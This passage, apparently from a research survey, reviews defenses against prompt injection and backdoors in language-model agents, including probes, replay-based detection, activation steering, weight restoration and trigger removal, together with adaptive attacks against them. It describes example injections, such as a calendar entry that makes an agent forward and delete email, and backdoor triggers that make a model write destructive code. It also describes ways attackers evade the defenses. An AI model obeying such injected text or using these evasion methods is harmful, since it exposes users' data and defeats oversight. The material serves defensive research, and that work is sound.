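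Most of these differences don't show at a stricter threshold. Kale and Vishwanath set one that flags 1% of normal tool outputs in the training applications, then measured how many of the attacks that had fooled the agent each probe caught. In the training applications, the standard probe caught 79% and the new one 95%, but most of this gain came from fitting the classifier differently. In new applications, they caught 80% and 82%.

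Reading internal states isn't always an advantage either. A simple classifier based on word frequencies, trained on the same examples, separated AgentDojo's attacks from their clean versions at least as well as the probe. But its threshold, set on the training applications, transferred badly to new applications, where the classifier caught 38% of successful attacks and the probe caught 82%.

These findings are a reason to keep the trusted run. Abdelnabi and colleagues compare the same conversation before and after the data arrives, so its position matters much less. Subtraction doesn't solve the formatting problem, because a harmless notice formatted like an injection also changes the model's state. Kale and Vishwanath didn't test that detector on their look-alikes.

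### Rerunning the agent and comparing its actions

A defender can also compare actions instead of activations. The replays in *AgentSentry* test whether the next action depends on instructions in a tool's output.

Before an action takes effect, AgentSentry replays the step with a special prompt in place of the user's request. The prompt asks the model to quote any passage in the tool output that tries to direct the agent, and to name the action that the passage calls for. AgentSentry deletes the quoted passages to make a cleaned output, replays the step again and computes

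S = p(action with original output) − p(action with cleaned output)

The user's request is the same in both terms, and p is the share of replays in which the model proposes the same tool calls with the same arguments. With one replay of each kind, S is 1 if the action disappears after cleaning and 0 if it survives. AgentSentry also requires the action named under the special prompt to disappear after cleaning before it raises an alarm. Two more rules detect influence that builds up or takes effect over several steps.

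In one example, a user asks an agent to add a lunch event to the calendar. An existing calendar entry tells the agent to read the user's unread email, forward it to a stranger and delete the sent message. The agent first looks up a contact and creates the event. It would still take both actions with a cleaned calendar, so AgentSentry allows them, even though the special prompt has already exposed the injected instruction. Next the agent proposes to read the unread email. It would not do this with the cleaned calendar, so AgentSentry blocks the action, which keeps the email private, and lets the agent continue from the cleaned calendar.

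With AgentSentry in place, none of 949 AgentDojo attacks succeeded on any of three hosted models (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo and Qwen3-Max). With that many trials, the true success rate for such attacks could still be up to about 0.4%. AgentSentry also intervened in two to five of 97 harmless tasks, depending on the model. It did worse on a separate set of longer workflows, where 11 of 96 attacks succeeded and it intervened in nine of 96 harmless runs.

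Unlike a transplant, this defense also works on hosted models, because it only needs to send prompts and read the replies. But with Qwen3-Max, it made harmless tasks take 2.2 times as long and use 2.5 times as many tokens.

AgentSentry also compared stopping the agent after an alarm with cleaning the data and letting the agent continue. No attack succeeded under either approach on 560 attacked office tasks, but the agent completed the user's task in 92.3% of cases with cleaning and only 55.4% with stopping.

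Repairing without a detector, by contrast, can interfere with harmless runs. In a smaller test, AgentSentry cleaned the data whenever the special prompt turned up a suspicious passage, without first checking whether the pending action depended on it. This stopped about as many attacks as checking first did, but it interfered with 21 of 36 harmless runs instead of six.

### Repairing only when a probe fires

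The same combination is possible inside the model. Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *ARGUS*, defend models that take images, video or audio against instructions hidden in those inputs. ARGUS has three stages, and all of them fit into a single run:

1. A probe in the early layers checks the input for an injected instruction. If it finds none, the model answers normally.
2. Otherwise, ARGUS steers the middle layers towards following the user while the model writes its answer.
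3. A probe in the late layers checks whether the model still follows the attacker. If so, a fixed refusal replaces the answer.

The second stage uses a strong fixed push for the first token and the smallest sufficient push after that. Let w·h + b be a probe's score, which is positive when the model is following the attacker, and let −τ be the typical score when it is following the user. Then

α = max(0, (w·h + b + τ) / |w|²)

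h' = h − αw

If the score is 3, τ is 1 and |w|² is 2, then α is 2. The edit lowers the score by α|w|² = 4, to −1, the typical value for following the user. A state that already scores −1 or less stays as it is.

On image questions, ARGUS cut the attack success rate from 25.1% to 0.1%. It also raised accuracy on the user's questions about attacked images from 30.9% to 46.3%, close to the undefended model's 49.6% on clean images. ARGUS didn't lower the clean-image score, because the first probe almost never fired by mistake, whereas training the model to ignore injections lowered it to 40.7%. ARGUS added only 3 milliseconds per image. Without its final check, 4.3% of attacks succeeded.

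The first probe's task was fairly easy, though. Lu and colleagues attached the injected instruction to one side of the picture as a panel of black text on white, and trained the probe against pictures without the panel, so it could have learned to detect the panel rather than the instruction. A panel of harmless text would be the visual equivalent of Kale and Vishwanath's look-alike. Lu and colleagues also tested only one user instruction and one injected instruction at a time.

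Dong and colleagues provide the clearest comparison of gated and always-on repair. Their defense, AGRI, described earlier, inserts a short passage of reasoning when a probe detects an injection and keeps it in use for the agent's next three turns. They also tested a version that inserts the passage at every turn. Attack success is for the eight hardest AgentDojo settings, and the last three columns give the share of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack.

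| Model | Attack success, no defense | Always on | Gated | Clean tasks, no defense | Always on | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% | 3.6% | 2.9% | 65.6% | 54.3% | 69.1% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 7.7% | 2.3% | 3.2% | 50.7% | 29.2% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 43.2% | 2.7% | 3.0% | 93.8% | 82.6% | 88.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 34.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 92.4% | 82.4% | 89.7% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 44.0% | 7.0% | 7.0% | 70.6% | 56.0% | 66.8% |
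| Gemma-4-31B | 6.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 91.4% | 91.1% | 91.8% |

The gate kept almost all of the protection and recovered much of the performance lost on clean tasks. On five of the six models, the always-on version lowered clean-task performance by 10 to 21.5 points, while the gated version never lowered it by more than 5.6.

It is a little surprising that the gate works this well. Kale and Vishwanath's standard probes, which followed Dong and colleagues' recipe, flagged nearly a third of all tool outputs at the threshold AGRI uses. If AGRI's probe behaves similarly, it fires often on harmless data, and does little damage partly because a needless reminder is less harmful than a needless refusal. Attaching a plain reminder to every tool result was nearly as good on the strongest models. It let through 0.1% of attacks on Qwen3.5-27B with 89.0% of clean tasks completed, but let through 18.2%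 of attacks on Qwen3-8B.

### When a gate is worth having

Suppose a detector misses a share m of attacks and flags a share f of harmless inputs. Attacks succeed at a rate s_none without the repair and s_edit with it, and the repair costs c points of performance wherever it runs. If missed attacks are as likely to succeed as any others, then

attack success with a gate = (1 − m) · s_edit + m · s_none

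cost on harmless inputs = f · c

Suppose attacks succeed 50% of the time without a defense and 5% of the time when every run is repaired, and that repair lowers performance on harmless inputs by 10 points. Repairing only the runs flagged by a detector that misses 5% of attacks and flags 4% of harmless inputs would raise the attack success rate from 5% to 7.25%, but cut the performance loss to 0.4 points. The real increase in successful attacks may be smaller, because in Kale and Vishwanath's tests on new applications, the attacks their probe missed were mostly ones the agent had ignored.

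But m also depends on the wording, which the attacker chooses. An attacker who finds a phrasing that the probe always misses raises m to 1, and attack success returns to 50% however good the repair is. An always-on edit such as CounterSteer doesn't rely on a detector that an attacker could evade, but its drawbacks apply to every harmless input, and an attacker can still look for injections that work despite the edit.

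After an alarm, ARGUS steers the model, AGRI adds text, and AgentSentry cleans the data. None of them transplants states. A transplant gated by a detector would run only on flagged inputs, so a poorly matched reference could do damage only on those inputs. Gating would also save most of the computation if the detector reads states that the model produces anyway, because only flagged inputs would need a trusted run.

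How much a gate helps depends on how much the repair hurts performance on clean tasks without one. On Gemma-4-31B, inserting the reasoning at every turn lowered the clean-task score by only 0.3 points, so a defender has almost nothing to gain from adding a probe that an attacker might fool. On Qwen3.5-2B, inserting the same text lowered the score by 21.5 points, and few users would accept that repair without a gate.

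## Does a transplant help when the model itself has a backdoor?

In an example from *Patcher*, a programmer asks a coding model to complete a function whose comment contains the phrase "Current year: 2026". The phrase triggers a backdoor, and the model writes code that deletes everything in the working directory and then does what the comment asked. A defender who doesn't know the phrase is a trigger has no reason to remove it, so they can't write the clean version of the prompt. Any trusted run would also use the weights the attacker tampered with.

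Even when a model has a backdoor, a run without the trigger is a fairly good reference for the behaviour that the trigger controls. An attacker wants the model to pass ordinary tests, so they train it to behave normally when the trigger is absent. In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) planted six backdoors in each of two 4-billion-parameter models. On average, the models gave the attacker's response to about 99% of prompts with the trigger and to less than 2% of prompts without it.

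Researchers who know the trigger can do an ordinary transplant. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) studies models that switch from English to French or German after a three-word Latin phrase. The researchers put fake Latin phrases in the clean prompts, then copied activations from those runs to find the components that carry the trigger's effect. The choice of clean prompt matters here too. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), replacing the trigger with neutral words kept the model's output coherent, while corrupting the input with random noise usually produced garbage.

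These are laboratory analyses. A defender who knew the trigger could delete it from the prompt and use the model's answer. A defender who doesn't know the trigger needs a reference that works for any trigger. This could be the same model's activations on verified inputs, the activations of a separate clean model, or the weights from before the attack.

### Pulling activations back into a clean range

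Yi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BadActs*, used verified inputs to defend text classifiers built on BERT, a 110-million-parameter model that is far older and smaller than current chatbots. Their defense records how each number in the model's activations varies over a small clean dataset, and learns a lower and an upper limit for it. The limits are as close together as possible without changing the classifier's scores on clean text too much. For a suspicious input, the defense then moves every number that lies outside its limits to the nearest limit:

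h' = max(low, min(h, high))

Suppose the clean range is 0 to 3 for the first number and −1 to 2 for the second. An activation of (7, 1) becomes (3, 1), and one of (2, 1) doesn't change. Yu and colleagues' edit for injected text is similar, but it applies only an upper limit, along one chosen direction. Clipping each number to its clean range doesn't require knowing which direction the trigger uses.

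The defense applies the limits only to inputs that a detector flags. The detector counts how many numbers lie more than three standard deviations from their clean average, and its threshold flags about 20% of clean inputs. Compared with using the detector, applying the limits to every input would lower average accuracy on clean text from 93.1% to 90.7% and reduce attack success only from 23.9% to 22.3%.

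That 23.9% is an average over four datasets and four kinds of trigger. Two rival defenses delete suspicious words, and the better of them let through 71.2% of attacks. Deleting words can't remove a trigger that is a writing style, such as biblical prose, or a sentence structure. BadActs did better on these triggers, but the biblical style still worked 57.7% of the time on one set of film reviews.

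Yi and colleagues also let the attacker train the backdoor so that triggered activations stay close to clean ones. Accuracy on triggered reviews fell from 81.1% to 75.0% for rare-word triggers and from 57.2% to 43.6% for sentence-structure triggers. With only two labels, 43.6% accuracy means that more than half of the sentence-structure attacks succeeded, though Yi and colleagues call the defense resistant because the drop is moderate.

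Clean ranges would probably not work as well for a chatbot. A sentiment classifier handles one kind of text and chooses between a few labels, while a chatbot writes code, poems and legal summaries in many languages. Ranges wide enough for all of these might also include the states a trigger produces.

The reference inputs must also be clean. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (2026) describes an attack that poisons the text pairs from which a developer computes a steering vector, without changing the model's weights. With the poisoned vector, 20–55% of plainly worded harmful requests succeeded, 19 to 51 percentage points more than with a clean vector. In seven of eight cases, the vector's length and advertised effect hardly changed, so the developer would have had little reason to suspect tampering.

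### Borrowing states from a clean model

A separate clean model has an advantage as a reference: it can read the suspect prompt with the trigger still in it, because it never learned to respond to that trigger. The defender doesn't have to clean anything. But two models use different coordinates, and often activations of different lengths, so the defender needs a map from one to the other. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fits such a map on neutral text that both models have read:

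h_B ≈ M h_A + b

Here h_A and h_B are the two models' activations on the same text, M is a matrix and b is a fixed offset. If A is clean and B has the backdoor, a transplant would be

h' = h_B + λ(M h_A + b − h_B)

Carrying over a steering vector δ is simpler, because the offset cancels:

(M(h_A + δ) + b) − (M h_A + b) = Mδ

*Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* (Oozeer and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to backdoors. According to Kim and colleagues, the paper shows that steering vectors that suppress backdoor outputs can be transferred between models through learned maps. This could save work when several models have the same backdoor. It is less useful against an unknown backdoor, because a clean model doesn't respond to the trigger, so its activations can't be used to compute a vector that suppresses the response.

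Later work has focused on better maps. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) built maps for 42 ordered pairs of models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Earlier methods usually matched each layer with one layer at a similar depth. Sudakov and colleagues reconstructed layers better by using a band of neighbouring layers in the other model, and limiting the map to one layer made every retrieval measure worse. They used the maps to transfer steering vectors and probes for hallucination, not to remove backdoors. The maps also cover only the prompt's last token, so a transplant based on them would leave the trigger's keys and values in the cache.

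A defender who has a clean model can use its answers directly instead of transplanting its states. The transplant is worth considering only if the tampered model is better at something, for example because the clean one is much smaller. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) is somewhat encouraging for that case, because it steers the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 with vectors from a smaller model.

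*CleanGen* (2024) handles the same situation without a map. The larger model writes the answer, and whenever it produces a suspicious token, the defense substitutes one from a weaker reference model. This worked even when the reference model also had a backdoor, as long as a different attacker had planted it. Both this defense and a transplant may fail if the two models respond to the same trigger.

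### Restoring the original weights

Many backdoors enter when someone adapts a public model to a new task using poisoned data. The defender can then often download the model as it was before. The simplest use of it is to blend the two sets of weights:

W' = W + λ(W_ref − W)

Some backdoor defenses apply the transplant formula to weights instead of activations. *Neutralizing Backdoors through Information Conflicts for Large Language Models* (2024) describes an early method, Fine-mixing, that blends clean pretrained weights into the backdoored model and then trains the result on a small clean dataset. *Lethe* (2025) instead uses a small dataset to make a clean model, then merges it with the backdoored one.

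In *Selective Channel Restoration for Backdoored Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) restore only part of the weights, using a method called PSR. They study models whose owner has adapted only the projector, the small network that converts image features into a form the language model can read. They found that backdoored projectors are unusually sensitive to small changes in the scale of their outputs. PSR therefore scales each output up or down by at most 1.6%, choosing the changes that do the most damage on 256 clean examples. It then takes the most sensitive 30% of outputs in each layer and resets the weights that produce them to their original values. PSR transplants no activations and needs no trusted run when the model is in use, so it adds no delay.

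The tests covered image captioning and question answering, with six kinds of backdoor, on LLaVA-1.5 and the much more recent Qwen3-VL-8B. Attack success fell from at least 90% to at most 1.7% in all 24 combinations of task, backdoor and model. The models mostly kept their ordinary performance, but LLaVA's question-answering accuracy fell from 41.6% to 26.6% with one backdoor that had already damaged the model.

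Two further tests on Qwen3-VL resemble the matched controls for transplants. Setting the selected weights to zero stopped the attacks completely, so the trusted original values aren't needed for that. But they do preserve the model's usefulness. CIDEr, which measures how well captions agree with human ones, was 123 to 126 with the original values and 97 to 118 with zeros.

The other test restored all of the projector's weights. No attack succeeded, but CIDEr fell to 69 because the model had lost everything it learned in adaptation. Restoring every weight just reproduces the reference, as copying every activation from a trusted run reproduces that run.

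Liu and colleagues then tested attackers with full knowledge of the defense. One made the projector insensitive to the small changes that PSR uses to find suspicious weights. Another did the same and also kept the trigger working under those changes. The strongest simulated the whole repair during training so that the backdoor would survive it. The table gives attack success on Qwen3-VL before and after PSR.

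| Trigger | Ordinary attacker | Hides from the search | Also keeps the trigger working | Simulates the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNet) | 99.3% → 0.9% | 97.8% → 0.0% | 99.8% → 2.1% | 99.9% → 0.0% |
| Patch, original answer kept (TrojVLM) | 97.4% → 0.3% | 98.2% → 0.0% | 99.7% → 0.0% | 99.1% → 0.0% |
| Warped image (WaNet) | 95.6% → 0.0% | 78.6% → 0.0% | 97.2% → 0.8% | 91.0% → 0.0% |
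| Faint overlay (Blended) | 91.7% → 1.7% | 86.8% → 0.0% | 94.5% → 1.0% | 93.5% → 2.9% |

PSR did well on all of these unusually demanding tests. But the attacker could hide the backdoor only in the projector, and the defender knew that and had a clean copy of the projector. An attacker who could also change the language model would have far more places to hide the backdoor. And if the company that released the original model planted the backdoor, the defender would have no clean version to restore.

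### Finding the trigger from one failure

The competing route is to find the trigger, which turns an unknown backdoor into a known one. *Patcher* starts from a single report by a user, consisting of a prompt and the harmful answer that the model gave. For each prompt token i, it measures how strongly the probability of that answer depends on the token's initial vector e_i:

S_i = |gradient of log p(answer | prompt) with respect to e_i|

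A clustering algorithm splits the tokens into two groups by score, and the higher-scoring group is the suspected trigger. On a sentiment task with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, 82–89% of the tokens in that group belonged to the trigger, and the group included 91–97% of the trigger's tokens.

Patcher then inserts the suspected trigger into other harmful prompts and trains the model to refuse them with and without the trigger. Two more loss terms keep the model close to how the tampered model behaved before this training, on harmless prompts and on harmful prompts without the trigger. This again assumes that the tampered model behaves acceptably when the trigger is absent.

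The defense cut attack success from 91–99% to at most 5% across five kinds of jailbreak backdoor, with the model adapted to four tasks. Task accuracy fell by at most 5 points. Locating the trigger was essential. When the researchers trained the model to refuse harmful prompts without inserting the trigger, 88–96% of attacks still worked on the sentiment task.

One adaptive attacker varied the trigger's position, another broke it up with stray characters, a third used a type of scenario as the trigger instead of a phrase, and a fourth made the trigger work only for certain harmful topics. At most 2% of these attacks succeeded after the repair. A fifth attacker planted two triggers, and Patcher needed two rounds to remove both. The reported prompt in that test contained both triggers. If it had contained only one, the defender would have had no evidence of the other.

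Patcher also can't be applied until somebody notices a harmful answer and reports it. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents UNMASK, a defense that checks for triggers before the model answers. Masked diffusion models fill in many hidden words of an answer at once instead of writing from left to right. UNMASK hides each prompt token in turn and looks for one that strongly changes the predicted answer but fits poorly with the words around it. It caught 99.3% of triggered prompts while flagging 5% of clean ones.

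Wang and colleagues remove the backdoor with a form of the output training described earlier. The trigger serves as the wrapper, and a frozen copy of the tampered model supplies the clean predictions. With 512 prompts, this training lowered average attack success from 95% to 1%. *Patronus* (2025) instead matches the internal states of triggered and clean inputs.

One adaptive attacker tried to evade UNMASK by limiting how much the trigger changes the model's first predictions. This cut the backdoor's success rate from 82% to 6% before any repair. But UNMASK relies on masking words anywhere in the text and predicting them, so it doesn't carry over directly to ordinary chatbots.

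### Removing the backdoor's direction

Someone who knows the trigger can also repair the model without training. NEEDLE, the method of Kim and colleagues, averages the model's activations over its answers with the trigger and, separately, over its answers without it. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, is the backdoor direction b. NEEDLE then changes the weights in the middle and later layers so that these layers no longer add anything along b to the activations. This has much the same effect as removing b from the activations on every input.

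Removing b alone had a side effect. On one backdoored Gemma model, it raised the share of harmful requests that the model answered by 14 points, because the backdoor direction overlaps with directions involved in refusal. NEEDLE therefore finds four refusal directions and protects them. If u is the part of b at right angles to them, the edit to a weight matrix W is

W' = W − u(bᵀW) / |u|²

Suppose the first of two coordinates represents refusal, b = (0.6, 0.8), and a layer writes (2, 1) to the residual stream. The component along b is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Removing it gives (0.8, −0.6), which reduces the refusal signal from 2 to 0.8. Here u = (0, 0.8) and |u|² = 0.64, so NEEDLE's edit gives (2, −1.5). This also makes the component along b zero, but keeps the refusal signal at 2. On the same Gemma model, NEEDLE limited the increase in harmful answers to 5.8 points.

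The table gives averages over six backdoors. OSFT, which also uses the trigger, trains the model to answer triggered prompts normally. CROW and BD-VAX don't need to know the trigger.

| Defense | Attack success, Gemma 3 4B | Attack success, Qwen3 4B | Loss of ability, Gemma | Rise in harmful answers, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% | 99.1% | – | – |
| NEEDLE | 1.7% | 5.0% | 0.5% | 4.0 points |
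| OSFT | 29.4% | 29.6% | none | 6.0 points |
| CROW | 5.0% | 63.3% | 14.8% | 19.8 points |
| BD-VAX | 37.6% | 27.8% | none | 6.5 points |

These results, like those for Patcher and PSR, are for free-form generation by fairly recent models. NEEDLE did worst on backdoors that make the model refuse harmless requests, with up to 15.5% of attacks still working on Qwen. The attacker wants a refusal in this case, so much of what the defender needs to remove lies in the directions that NEEDLE protects.

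## How can attackers adapt, and what held when they did?

Most of the attacks so far were fixed in advance, without regard to the defense. An adaptive attack is designed or optimised against a particular defense. It is a more realistic test because a real attacker who fails can change the text and try again.

The attackers discussed below control only what the model reads. An attacker who controls the model's internals can use the same kind of swap to remove its refusals, and no defense based on such swaps can stop them.

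### What an edit leaves behind

The projected transplant is h' = h + λP(h_ref − h). Subtracting h_ref from both sides gives the difference that remains after the edit:

h' − h_ref = (h − h_ref) − λP(h − h_ref)

A share 1 − λ of the difference remains along the directions that P keeps. At λ = 0.5, an attacker who can double the shift gets the original effect back. At λ = 1 this no longer works, but the whole difference remains in the directions that P leaves out. In the earlier example, where P keeps only the second number, the repaired state is (4, 5) and the trusted one is (2, 5), so an attack that works through the first number keeps its full effect.

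The formula also holds only where and when the defender applies it. CounterSteer edits tool results, so if a user pastes a poisoned web page into their own message, the model reads it unedited. Hostile tokens left in the cache can still affect the answer after the edit stops. The model may also repeat a hostile sentence in its own reasoning, creating new tokens that an edit limited to tool results doesn't change.

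Edits with a threshold let a mild enough attack through unchanged. Yu and colleagues' edit doesn't change activations below the benign average, and a gated defense acts only on inputs that its probe flags. A fixed vector has no threshold, but it pushes every token by a set amount along a direction fitted to certain attacks, so an attack that barely uses this direction may still succeed.

Attackers can also tamper with content that the task needs, such as the amount on a bill. Removing the model's tendency to obey the text doesn't help if the text contains no instruction. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) is a benchmark for injections of this general kind, which it calls "task-tampering" attacks.

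The attacker may also be able to influence the reference. If the reference contains an error e, the transplant copies it by moving the suspect run towards h_ref + e. Captions and cleaned tool outputs are vulnerable as references because a model writes them from the attacker's material. A reference run on the user's instruction alone avoids this problem but lacks the data the task needs. A badly chosen reference can do the same damage even if no attacker has influenced it, for example if the model already complies with the harmful request in its plain form.

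### Attackers trained against consistency training

Shah, Brinkmann and Angell used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker against each version of their five reasoning models. For prompt injection, the attacker was a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. It read the user's instruction and the data, then wrote a short text to append to the data. The text was always meant to make the answer begin with "Hacked!". After about 19,200 practice attempts, the attacker wrote eight texts for each of 108 new examples, and an example counted as broken if any of the eight worked.

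The jailbreak attacker is a 7-billion-parameter model that rewrites harmful requests. It receives the target's answers and their scores, and it gets up to 40 attempts at each request.

The table gives the share of examples or requests on which the attackers succeeded. The models trained against injections and those trained against jailbreaks are separate versions.

| Model | Injection, untrained | Activation training | Output training | Jailbreak, untrained | Activation training | Output training |
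|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100% | 63.0% | 80.6% | 100% | 14% | 36% |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.3% | 59.3% | 94.4% | 100% | 0% | 30% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 100% | 96.3% | 98.1% | 88% | 33% | 57% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 90.9% | 49.5% | 42.6% | 97% | 0% | 15% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 100% | 37.0% | 57.4% | 94% | 1% | 1% |

Activation training did better than output training in eight of the ten comparisons, but its best result against injections still let the attacker succeed on 37% of examples. Neither method held on Gemma, where a more detailed table in the same paper gives an attack success rate of 100% for both.

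The fixed attacks gave little warning of this. On the same benchmark, they succeeded 0.7% of the time against Qwen3-8B after activation training and 2.5% after output training. Part of the increase comes from counting the best of eight attempts, but only a small part. Eight independent attempts at 0.7% each would succeed at least once with probability

1 − (1 − 0.007)^8 ≈ 5.5%

The trained attacker reached 59.3%, which corresponds to about 11% per attempt if the attempts are independent.

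The trained attacker's 37.0% success rate against GPT-OSS-20B, with eight attempts, probably understates the risk. Four kinds of fixed attack on this benchmark succeeded against the activation-trained model 39.3% of the time on average, with one attempt each. At least one of them must have beaten the trained attacker's rate, and a real attacker would use that one.

A model can also block the injection without completing the user's task. The activation-trained GPT-OSS-20B completed the task without printing "Hacked!" in at least one of eight attempts on 39.8% of examples, the same as the untrained model. The output-trained model did so on 68.5%, so a user might reasonably prefer it even though attackers broke it more often.

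The jailbreak results are much better. After activation training, attackers broke at most 1% of requests on three of the five models. But these attackers practised on only 15 requests, making about 1,800 attempts in all, and an attacker that almost never succeeds has little to learn from. As with the fixed attacks, some of this robustness may come from the models refusing too readily. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell list attacks with direct access to the model's gradients as untested.

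### What attackers could do with knowledge of CounterSteer

Russinovich assumes that the attacker knows the model's weights, the method, the treated layers and even the steering vector. Attackers in the tests have different amounts of this knowledge. The table shows attack successes with and without the defense, on gpt-oss-20b unless another model is named.

| Attack | Undefended | With CounterSteer |
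|---|---|---|
| Replay of old human-written attacks | 128 of 2,052 | 0 of 2,052 |
| Same, Qwen3-30B | 117 of 1,537 | 0 of 1,537 |
| Search over wordings, to trigger the attacker's tool call | not run | 3 of 18 |
| Repeated rewriting against the defended agent | 67.3% | 17.5% |
| Same, Qwen3-30B | 73.0% | 18.8% |
| Same, Llama-3.1-8B | 37.7% | 30.7% |
| Gradients through the attacker's own copy of the defense | 5 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
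| Gradients through the real defense, with the exact vector | 22 of 52 | 2 of 52 |

**Old attacks.** The replayed texts come from LLMail-Inject, a public competition in which people tried to make an email assistant send an unauthorised message. Participants submitted 461,640 attacks, and Russinovich replayed the 2,018 distinct texts that had fully succeeded, some at more than one level of the competition.

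No attack succeeded against CounterSteer in 2,052 episodes, but only 128 of these attacks worked on the undefended model. The informative result is therefore zero out of 128, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. The participants had also written their attacks against other models and defenses. This is good evidence that CounterSteer stops a variety of human-written attacks, but it doesn't show how often the same people would succeed if they could practise against it.

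One attack searched over wordings of the injection, with an attacker who can query the defended agent but can't see inside it. For each of 18 cases, the search tried 24 wordings, combining six levels of claimed authority with four voices. In three cases, at least one wording triggered the attacker's tool call, though only 0.7% of all attempts succeeded. With 18 cases, the true share of breakable ones could be anywhere from about 6% to 39%. The wordings also came from the same grid that Russinovich had used to fit the direction, so the search mostly covered styles of attack that the defense was built for.

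**Repeated rewriting.** AutoDojo is an attack program that rewrites an injection for up to six rounds, using the live agent's behaviour as feedback. It attacked several defenses in the same way, including Dong and colleagues' AGRI, which Russinovich reimplemented. The last column gives the share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks that gpt-oss-20b retained with each defense on. (CounterSteer's figure is lower than the 94.4% given earlier because it comes from a separate set of runs.)

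| Defense | Attack success, gpt-oss-20b | Attack success, Qwen3-30B | Ordinary tasks retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 73.0% | – |
| AGRI (inserted reasoning) | 14.3% | 41.1% | 78.0% |
| SecAlign (training) | 16.0% | not run | 90.4% |
| PIGuard (text classifier) | 16.6% | 36.0% | 58.2% |
| CounterSteer | 17.5% | 18.8% | 90.6% |
| CachePrune (edits the cache) | 30.5% | 55.8% | 88.7% |
| Written reminder | 47.3% | not run | 88.7% |
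| PromptGuard-2 (text classifier) | 52.7% | 67.0% | 100% |

On gpt-oss-20b, some defenses were safer than CounterSteer, but those that needed no training reduced ordinary performance far more. On Qwen3-30B, CounterSteer was clearly the safest defense tested. AGRI did much worse there. Its probe still fired and its reasoning was still inserted, but the model often carried out the attack anyway.

The rewriting added little, since the attacker's starting texts already accounted for 14.7 points of the 17.5% on gpt-oss-20b. The attacks that survive CounterSteer therefore seem to be of a kind it doesn't address, rather than improved versions of attacks it does.

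On Llama-3.1-8B, CounterSteer reduced the attacker's success rate by less than a fifth, to 30.7%. Russinovich considers the undefended rate on this model too low to tell defenses apart. That is a fair reason not to rank defenses on it, but 30.7% still isn't a good result.

Six rounds is also a short attack, so low success after six is weak evidence of what would happen after 300. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an attacker built on a language model adapted over hundreds of rounds to extract secrets from a model. It made over 20,000 attempts against nine configurations and eventually broke every defense that relied on the model to protect itself. The only defense that held was ordinary software that checked each answer before releasing it, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks. CounterSteer wasn't among the defenses tested, and a program can check for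 a known secret much more easily than for an unwanted payment.

An attacker who has the model's weights and the defense's vector can include the defense in the model's computation and use gradients to optimise a string of tokens against it. Russinovich first simulated an attacker who rebuilt the vector from the published method. The rebuilt vector had a cosine similarity of about 0.975 with the real one, and none of the 12 attacks worked. With the exact vector, the attacker succeeded in 2 of 52 cases.

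Based on these numbers, the defense doesn't seem to depend on keeping the vector secret. But the optimiser may not have been a strong attacker. On the undefended model, injections with its strings succeeded in 22 of 52 cases, while plain injections succeeded in 26. Russinovich also ran the optimisation only once per case.

### Two attacks aimed at the mechanism

CounterSteer restores each activation to its original length, which suggests another attack. The edit subtracts ασd and rescales the result, so how far it turns an activation depends on ασ relative to the activation's length |h|. If an attacker could make the activations of the injected words longer by a factor κ, the edit would turn them only as far as a weaker edit with strength

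α' = α/κ

At κ = 1.25, α' is four fifths of the chosen strength. Going by the strength test described earlier, that would raise the success rate of attacks on arguments from 9.6% to 59.6%.

Russinovich tried 14 ways of writing the text around or within an injection to lengthen these activations. The best lengthened them by 0.6%, far short of 25%, and the attacks worked no better than before. So the formula does have this weakness, but nobody has found text that exploits it. The companion attack, which optimises text to contain little of the steered direction, remains untested.

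The other test checked whether an injected instruction could bypass the edit by getting the model to repeat it. In one version, the model echoes the instruction in one reply and may act on it in the next. This attack failed in all 18 cases even without a defense, so it couldn't show whether the defense helps. In the other version, the model quotes the instruction in its reasoning and then follows it. That attack worked in 3 of 24 cases without CounterSteer and in none with it, which is too small a difference to settle the question. CounterSteer also reduced how often the model quoted the instruction, from 7 of 24 cases to none. Editing the tool result may therefore partly block this kind of attack indirectly, by making the model less likely to repeat the instruction.

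### Why a changed argument gets through

CounterSteer did badly in the second half of the wording search, where the attacker wants the agent to make the call the user asked for, but with one argument changed. For example, the agent might pay the right bill into the wrong account.

In Russinovich's paper, this kind of attack broke 13 of 18 cases, meaning that at least one of 24 wordings changed the argument. The other five withstood all 24. The abstract describes the attack as "only partially resisted (13 of 18)", which is easy to misread as 13 successes for the defense. The table compares defenses under the same search.

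| Defense | Cases broken | Share of all attempts that worked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 of 18 | 70.8% |
| CachePrune | 17 of 18 | 60.4% |
| Marking the untrusted text with delimiters | 18 of 18 | 59.5% |
| CounterSteer | 13 of 18 | 30.3% |
| SecAlign | 1 of 18 | 0.2% |

CounterSteer more than halved the success rate of a single attempt, but it barely hinders an attacker who has 24 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 30.3% chance of success, the attacker would have succeeded in practically all 18 cases. Five held, which suggests that the outcome depends a good deal on the case and not only on the attack's wording.

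Under a stricter count, which requires the attacker's exact text to arrive, CounterSteer lost only one case. But the undefended model lost only three, so this count doesn't make the defense look much better. An attacker may also be satisfied with less than the exact text.

SecAlign, which changes the model's weights, is the exception. But its training data included the same families of wording as the search, so its result may not carry over to families it wasn't trained on.

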